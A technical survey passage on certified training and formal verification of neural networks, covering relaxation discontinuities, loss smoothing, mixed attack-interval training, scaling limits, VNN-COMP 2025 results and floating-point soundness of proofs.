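A bound is continuous if it never jumps when the weights change slightly. CROWN's bound can jump because its lower line switches between slopes 0 and 1. For example, the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 has one weight, w, and an input x in [−1, 1]. When w is between −1 and 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and the lower bound is 1, which is exact. When w is just above 0, CROWN uses slope 1 and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The bound's derivative with respect to w does not reflect this drop on either side. The hybrid box jumps when a neuron becomes stable, because it then replaces an interval with an exact formula. DeepZ avoids both kinds of jump because its slope, u/(u − l), approaches 0 or 1 smoothly as a neuron becomes stable.

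Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights change. The running example shows it if we give x1 a weight w, so that a = wx1 − x2 and the pre-activation bounds are −1 and w. The upper bounds on x2 + c are then

1 + w with intervals,

1 + w²/(1 + w) with DeepZ or CROWN.

The interval bound is a straight line in w, while the other is a ratio of polynomials. Later layers add and multiply such ratios, which raises their degree. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest degree that can result. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formula gives a sensitivity of 1 for intervals and up to 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, which is a worst-case limit rather than a measured degree. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

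The table fits this account, since only intervals have both good properties, but the five relaxations differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment gives better evidence that continuity matters. The team widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount ω at both ends. In other versions, the widening varied between 0 and ω and jumped back to 0 at regular points, which made them discontinuous but never looser than the first. With ω = 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% on MNIST. With one jump per unit of the neuron's range, the result was 81.8%, so the extra tightness outweighed the jumps. With 1,000 jumps per unit it fell to 57.0%, and raising ω to 2 lowered it to 11.3%, about the score of a network that always answers with the same digit.

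Repairing a relaxation proved difficult. Keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, stops the switching but creates a new jump where a neuron turns off. Removing that jump too makes the relaxation much looser. None of the modified relaxations outperformed intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima cause the problem, smoothing them out should let tighter relaxations train better networks. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small Gaussian changes to the weights, and proves that the smoothed loss is continuous and has shallower local optima. In the one-weight example, smoothing with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the jump into a slope, with the bound falling from 0.85 at w = −0.1 to 0.54 at 0 and 0.27 at 0.1.

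The first method, PGPE, estimates the slope of the smoothed loss by evaluating the original loss many times with randomly changed weights. The table gives verified accuracy for a small three-layer network. A complete verifier checked every network, so the results do not depend on how well each relaxation works for verification.

| Task | Intervals, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
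|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beat intervals on all four tasks, as the optimisation account predicts. But at the two larger radii, ordinary interval training was still best. PGPE made interval training worse on all four tasks, probably because its slope estimates are poor. It used 256 samples per step, which cover only 128 directions in a network with more than 5,000 weights. Some runs took over a week on eight graphics processors.

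A faster method, RGS, averages the gradients at two randomly changed settings of the weights, which only doubles the computation needed for training. However, the averaged gradient doesn't reflect jumps. In the one-weight example, the gradient is 0 below the jump and 1 above it, so the average is never negative, even where the smoothed bound is falling steeply. Any gains from RGS must therefore have another source.

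Balauca and colleagues used RGS on a five-layer network. The table gives its clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) and then its verified accuracy, both on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP combines the interval loss with an attack.

| Training method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 54.92%, 45.36% | 41.05%, 29.12% |
| CROWN | 65.43%, 53.16% | Not given |
| CROWN with RGS | 67.88%, 54.91% | 40.10%, 25.25% |
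| CROWN with RGS, starting from interval-trained weights | Not given | 41.66%, 29.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03%, 53.81% | 44.53%, 29.62% |

At radius 2/255, CROWN beats intervals by almost 8 points even without smoothing, so the paradox does not hold on this network. At 8/255, it persists despite smoothing. Jumps and sensitivity therefore explain at most part of the paradox, and the radius clearly matters. Balauca and colleagues speculate that a larger radius makes many more neurons unstable, and that a network then needs the stronger pressure of the interval loss to become verifiable. They add that there may be other, undiscovered causes.

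### Limits on what a network can represent

A rival explanation for the weak results of certified training is that relaxations limit which functions a network can compute with exact bounds. Baader and colleagues' theorems on these limits could help to explain why certified networks of every kind are less accurate than ordinary ones. They cannot explain the paradox, however, because tighter relaxations can bound more functions exactly, which should give them an advantage.

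The two accounts are compatible. Baader and colleagues expect tighter relaxations to produce better networks once someone solves the optimisation problem, and the results at small radii are consistent with that. Since even the best single-neuron relaxation cannot bound the maximum exactly, Mao and colleagues suggest training for multi-neuron relaxations instead. PGPE could do this in principle, because it needs no gradient of the bound. It has already been used with α-CROWN to train a network of about 1,100 weights, but verified accuracy was only slightly higher than with CROWN (85.15% against 85.00%).

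### Mixing attacks with intervals

The most successful methods still use intervals but give them less influence. SABR, published in 2023, first runs an attack to find a harmful input. It then places a small box of radius τε around that input, moving the box's centre if necessary to keep the box inside the ball, and computes interval bounds over the box. Setting τ = 1 gives ordinary interval training, and as τ approaches 0 the method becomes adversarial training.

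MTL-IBP, from 2024, mixes the two losses directly:

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (loss at the attacked input).

A closely related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss. For CIFAR-10, De Palma sets τ to 0.01 and MTL-IBP's α to 0.004 at radius 2/255, and to 0.7 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.004 can matter when the bounds are loose. If the interval bound on a margin is −500, the interval loss is about 500 and adds 2 to the total.

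The mixed losses are not sound upper bounds on the worst-case loss, except when they reduce to pure interval training. This does not affect the final proof, because a sound verifier checks the finished network. But a loose relaxation can no longer verify the network easily. According to figures Kaulen and colleagues collected, an incomplete verifier proved 51.35% of test images robust on an MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while branch and bound proved 63.24%. Training a network to be verified with a few case splits thus gives better accuracy than training it to be verified with none.

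### The best current results

Comparisons of training methods depend heavily on tuning. *CTBENCH* tuned old and new methods in the same way and found that the newer ones' advantage shrank considerably. Kaulen and colleagues then searched each method's settings for the best combinations of clean and verified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 colour images in 200 classes, tuning alone raised SABR's clean accuracy from 28.85% to 40.61% and its verified accuracy from 20.46% to 28.86%.

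They found that at small radii, SABR was usually better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for verified accuracy. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the methods barely differed in verified accuracy. Plain interval training reached 35.35% verified and 50.98% clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 35.27% and 54.18%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, plain interval training had the highest verified accuracy in their comparison, 94.00%.

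De Palma improved on CC-IBP by adding a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The new network, CC-Dist, is trained to keep the values in its last hidden layer close to the teacher's when the input is perturbed. The table shows the leading recent results for ReLU networks trained with relaxations. The last column gives the teacher's clean accuracy, to show how much accuracy is lost in making the network verifiable.

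| Dataset and radius | Method and source | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Teacher's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 88.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% | 88.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, *CTBENCH* | 54.28% | 35.41% | 78.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 55.18% | 35.05% | 78.16% |
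| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% | 47.18% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 43.86% | 27.61% | 47.18% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% | 40.30% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls by about 7 or 8 points at radius 2/255 and by more than 20 points at 8/255. Verification proves the teachers robust on only 1.2% and 0.0% of the first 500 images. De Palma notes that networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change do better at 8/255, and suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental weakness at that radius.

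All these figures are probably too high, because the researchers followed the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images from the CIFAR-10 training set, every method did worse at 2/255, though training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

The last row of the table covers the largest dataset, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Training took roughly four days on one graphics processor, and verification took roughly twelve days. The network had only seven layers, and each colour channel of a pixel could change by at most one step on its 0-to-255 brightness scale.

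## What happens on large networks

Large networks are hard to verify because a relaxation's errors compound from layer to layer, and the methods that slow this growth take a lot of time and memory. Even a finished proof may not cover the network as it runs, because the proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, while computers round their results.

### How errors compound

The effect is easiest to see without activation functions. In a chain of linear layers with n inputs and n outputs each, where every weight is randomly 1/√n or −1/√n, interval arithmetic multiplies the radius at each layer by the sum of the absolute weights into each output, n × 1/√n = √n. If each input ranges over [−1, 1] and n = 1,024, the radius after three layers is 32³ = 32,768.

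The real outputs vary far less. The three layers together form one linear map, whose coefficients are again about 1/√n in size because positive and negative weights largely cancel. Their absolute values add up to about √(2n/π), or roughly 26, and adding layers doesn't change this sum. The interval bounds are therefore more than 1,200 times too wide after three layers, and each further layer makes them another 32 times wider.

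Backward substitution gives the exact range here because it multiplies the matrices together before it bounds anything. It loses much of this advantage when a ReLU follows each of the first two layers. On the interval [−r, r], the two parallel lines around a ReLU have slope 0.5 and are r/2 apart. The sloped part can still cancel in later layers, but the gap acts like a new interval of radius r/4. Adding up n such gaps with weights of size 1/√n gives a radius of √n·r/4, which is 8r in this network. Intervals grow by a factor of 16 per layer in the same network, because a ReLU halves the radius by turning [−r, r] into [0, r] and the weights then multiply it by √n.

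| Radius of an output after three layers, n = 1,024 | Without ReLUs | With ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 32,768 | 8,192 |
| Linear bounds with parallel lines | 26 | about 2,260 |
| True value | 26 | at most about 128 |

The limit of 128 comes from the lengths of the vectors. An input vector has length at most √n = 32, a random matrix of this kind at most roughly doubles a vector's length, and a ReLU never increases it. Each row of the last matrix has length 1, so no output can exceed about 2 × 2 × 32 = 128. Linear bounds grow half as fast as intervals when every neuron is unstable, but they are still at least 17 times too wide after three layers.

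### Width, radius and unstable neurons

Verifiers usually work with much smaller regions, in which many neurons are stable. Suppose the inputs vary by only ε = 0.01 around a point whose entries are all 1 or −1. The table gives the expected share of neurons that a verifier would treat as unstable, assuming the values in each layer are normally distributed.

| Width and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
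|---|---|---|---|
| 64, intervals | 6% | 35% | 99% |
| 64, linear bounds | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 1,024, intervals | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024, linear bounds | 25% | 60% | 100% |

The increase from 6% to 25% in the first layer is real, since the bounds there are exact. It occurs because a wider layer adds up more inputs, each of which can move. Most of the increase in later layers comes from the relaxation. Treating the wide network as linear near the central point gives a share of about 20% for neurons that can really switch in the second and third layers. Loose bounds make more neurons look unstable, and each of those neurons adds a gap that loosens the next layer's bounds.

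Whether this feedback takes hold depends on the width n and the radius ε. When few first-layer neurons are unstable, the gaps widen the second layer's linear bounds about 0.24εn times as much as the inputs do. This ratio is about 0.15 at width 64 and 2.5 at width 1,024. Doubling the width therefore loosens the bounds roughly as much as doubling the radius.

Trained networks do not have random weights, and training for verifiability can suppress much of this growth. In Salman and colleagues' measurements, the loss grew with depth for fully connected networks but not for convolutional ones. This may be because a convolutional neuron adds up only a small window of values, so the relevant n is much smaller than the layer's size.

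A network can also acquire unstable neurons without any change in what it computes. If z always lies in [1, 3], then ReLU(z) is simply z, and the neuron needs no relaxation. But z also equals

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which contains two unstable neurons. With a separate triangle for each, a verifier that previously knew this value exactly can now be wrong by 0.5 in either direction.

A program called Relusplitter destabilises neurons in this general way to turn existing test problems into harder ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes 220 problems from its developers, some with original networks and some with rewritten ones. According to the report, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of them, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%. But nnenum solved every problem in the separate benchmark on aircraft networks, which were among the networks Relusplitter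 started from. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Relusplitter set also contains image classifiers and has different time limits.

### Time and memory

To bound one layer by backward substitution, a verifier takes one step for each layer on the way back to the input. Bounding all L layers this way takes 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 steps, which is 55 for 10 layers and 5,050 for 100. An ordinary pass through the network takes L steps.

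Each step also needs more memory than in an ordinary pass. The verifier stores a matrix of coefficients with one row for every neuron it is bounding and one column for every neuron in the layer it has reached. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 neurons, so a full matrix between two such layers has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 GB in single precision. If the lower and upper lines have different slopes, the verifier needs two of these matrices. Together they would take up 34 GB, more than the 24 GB of memory on the largest graphics processor that entrants could choose in VNN-COMP 2025.

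VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has 3.2 million neurons in each of its first two layers. A full matrix between those layers would take up 41 TB, while the network's own 138 million parameters fit in about 0.6 GB.

Most entries in such a matrix are zero, because each convolutional neuron reads only a small window of the previous layer. With 3 × 3 windows and 64 channels, at most 576 entries per row can be non-zero, and storing only those reduces the 41 TB to 7.4 GB. GPUPoly, the verifier from *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, uses this sparsity to run a DeepPoly analysis on a graphics processor. The saving shrinks as the substitution goes further back, because the windows widen to 5 × 5 after two layers and 7 × 7 after three. A verifier can also process the rows in batches, which limits memory use but doesn't change the total computation.

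α,β-CROWN relies on a library called auto_LiRPA for its linear bounds. The VNN-COMP 2025 report describes auto_LiRPA as a graphics-processor implementation that supports convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, transformers, and general computation graphs. This generality saves users from deriving new formulas for every architecture, but it does not remove the quadratic number of steps.

Verifiers reduce that number by using a faster method for some of the bounds. If intervals already prove that a neuron is stable, the verifier can skip its row without loosening the linear bounds, because backward substitution never uses that neuron's exact limits. In the random network of width 64, intervals leave only 35% of the second layer to bound. At width 1,024 they leave all of it, so the shortcut saves no work on the larger network, which has more rows to bound.

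A more drastic option is to bound all the hidden layers with intervals and use backward substitution only for the output. This takes L backward steps instead of L(L + 1)/2. The next table shows the effect on the same random networks, again for ε = 0.01. The outputs are typically about 0.5 in size.

| Hidden layers | Output | Radius, width 64 | Radius, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | 1.3 | 82 |
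| Intervals | Linear bounds | 0.18 | 40 |
| Linear bounds | Linear bounds | 0.039 | 2.4 |
| Network treated as linear near the central point | | 0.032 | 0.13 |

At width 64, the shortcut's bound is still tight enough to determine the sign of a typical output. At width 1,024, the shortcut only halves the interval bound, and even the full calculation gives a radius of 2.4, which is too large to determine the sign of an output near 0.5 or −0.5.

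### Results from VNN-COMP 2025

The annual VNN-COMP contest is the broadest test of verifiers. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, so the organisers tested seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related problems with a total time limit of six hours, so a tool often had less than two minutes per problem. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The table gives the organisers' results for the regular benchmarks, in order of final rank.

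| Tool | Main method | Properties proved | Properties refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and case splitting | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | Network abstraction and clause learning | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | Star sets | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | Star sets, zonotopes and linear bounds | 810 | 786 |

(Clause learning, borrowed from logic solvers, records combinations of cases that cannot occur so that the search avoids them later. The seventh tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and does not give sound proofs.)

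α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%, and 606 of the 749 extended ones, or 81%. These totals flatter the relaxations. About 42% of its regular answers were refutations, which require only a violating input. Another 433 were proofs about networks of about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences.

Which problems stay unsolved depends on more than size. In the next table, the number of inputs includes only those that effectively vary, and the last two columns give the share of problems solved.

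| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 20.6% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% | 77.8% |
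| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 51.5% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 43.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 41.5% |

Most of the large networks that α,β-CROWN handled completely have only a few inputs that vary. A verifier can split the input region of such a network, and many neurons stay stable because the region is small. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet over a third of their problems remained unsolved.

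All but one of α,β-CROWN's 124 failures on the regular benchmarks came from image classifiers trained on standard datasets. The fully connected classifiers were harder than they appear from their row, because α,β-CROWN refuted 131 of the 180 properties and proved only 22 of the other 49.

The choice of problems also affects these percentages. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks exclude properties that a plain version of CROWN could already prove, so the solved shares understate how often the tools would succeed on randomly chosen images. But the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary classifiers of the same size.

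On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 problems (95%), far more than α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to at least 19 of those claims. NNV also has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of the 190 results may not be proofs.

The organisers concluded that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with case splitting on graphics processors.

### Running an analysis and proving something useful

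An analysis can run on a large network without proving anything useful about it. Interval arithmetic is fast enough to run on nearly any network, but in the random network above it bounds an output of typical size 0.5 only to within 82.

Tight bounds on a large network may also cover only a very small region of inputs. The VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, so a verifier can treat most of that layer as constant. This helps explain how nnenum proved 14 of the 18 properties without a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN proved 17 and refuted the other. The practical value of each proof depends on how many pixels may change and by how much.

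Another benchmark concerns indoor robots, whose cameras may move slightly between pictures. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN solved at least 99% of its problems, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. The benchmark's description gives a camera movement of 0.01 millimetres as an example perturbation, which is much less than a robot's camera will usually move.

Several benchmarks also replace the network of interest with something simpler. The sentence classifiers take their inputs from a much larger language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the classifier. The object-detection benchmark based on YOLOv2 replaces the main part of the original model with a much smaller network. These are reasonable ways to make progress, but a high score on these benchmarks is not evidence that current methods can verify the original systems.

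### Proofs about real numbers and rounded arithmetic

Computers store most real numbers only approximately, in floating-point form, and round the result of each operation. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In double precision, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^53 leaves it unchanged. The sum

1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53

is therefore 2 when computed from left to right, but 0 if the computer starts with 2^53 and adds the ones afterwards.

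A careful verifier allows for rounding by lowering every lower bound and raising every upper bound whenever a result is inexact. Adding the sum above from left to right involves no rounding, so the verifier's interval is [2, 2]. That interval is correct for real numbers but wrong for a computer that adds in the other order.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if it bounds what the deployed network computes. They prove that interval, zonotope and polyhedral methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Because of rounding, the deployed network's output can depend on the order of additions, which can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and can vary between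 runs on the same machine.

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues built versions of a small MNIST classifier with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. On a graphics processor, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly when given ten at a time, but only 0.11% when given one at a time. They then ran eight verifiers, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, some in several configurations. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

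These networks were built to deceive, so the experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found failures on trained networks without altering any weights. They adjusted an image's brightness until a complete verifier could barely prove it robust, then searched for a nearby image that the network would misclassify because of rounding, even though the proof ruled out any such image. An attacker who can choose the inputs could exploit this, but a natural image is unlikely to lie so close to the limit of what can be proved.

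Rounding has also affected ordinary verification work. Jia and Rinard note that other researchers had found that two complete verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, occasionally gave wrong answers on large benchmarks. At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published a second set of scores that accepted violations with a tolerance of 0.000001. Under this rule, 19 of NNV's proofs on CIFAR-100 counted as wrong, and its score on that benchmark fell from the highest to zero.

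False proofs can come from software bugs as well as rounding. One benchmark that year contained 50 properties, all false by design, with counterexamples that are hard to find. CORA reported proofs of 18 of them and NeuralSAT of 12, which the benchmark's designers attributed to probable bugs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but its own team had designed the benchmark.

### What sound rounding requires

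If the deployed network always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rule, a verifier can follow the same steps and round outwards. Szász and colleagues confirm that bound propagation is then practically sound. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to allow for every possible order, and they suspect that finding the one that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

A standard bound from numerical analysis avoids that search because it holds for every order of addition. When a computer adds n products, the error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u, the largest relative error of one rounding, is 2^−53 in double precision. For the four-term sum above, the bound allows an error of about 8, so the interval around the exact answer of 2 also contains 0.

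Accounting for rounding error loosens the bounds, especially on large networks. In single precision, the unit roundoff u is 2^−24. For the random network of width 1,024, the bound on the first layer's rounding error is 1,024 × 2^−24 × 32, or about 0.002. If the verifier passes this error forward as an interval, the bound grows about 16-fold per layer and reaches 0.5 in the third, as large as a typical output. The actual rounding error would normally be far smaller. Running the network in double precision reduces the third-layer bound to about 10^−9 but makes the network slower. The verifier could also track the rounding errors with linear bounds, so that some of them cancel.

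Outward rounding also takes extra time and memory. A verifier that stores each coefficient as a small interval, as DeepZ does, needs twice the memory, and multiplying two intervals can take four ordinary multiplications. Exact approaches are slower still. According to Jia and Rinard, some logic solvers can model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but the ones used on neural networks did not, in order to run faster. Mixed-integer solvers with exact or conservative arithmetic also existed in 2020, but their performance was limited and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

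Faster ways of running a network can invalidate the error bound too. Some libraries compute convolutions with the Winograd algorithm, which uses fewer multiplications but produces larger rounding errors. A bound for directly computed sums does not cover this algorithm. Jia and Rinard expect that verifiers could be extended to such algorithms, but leave open how tight the results would be.

Both teams point to networks that avoid floating-point numbers. A quantised network stores its weights and values as integers or with a fixed number of digits after the point. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no value exceeds the available range, so the verifier and the deployed network can compute exactly the same results. The verifier has to analyse the quantised network itself, because a proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised one.
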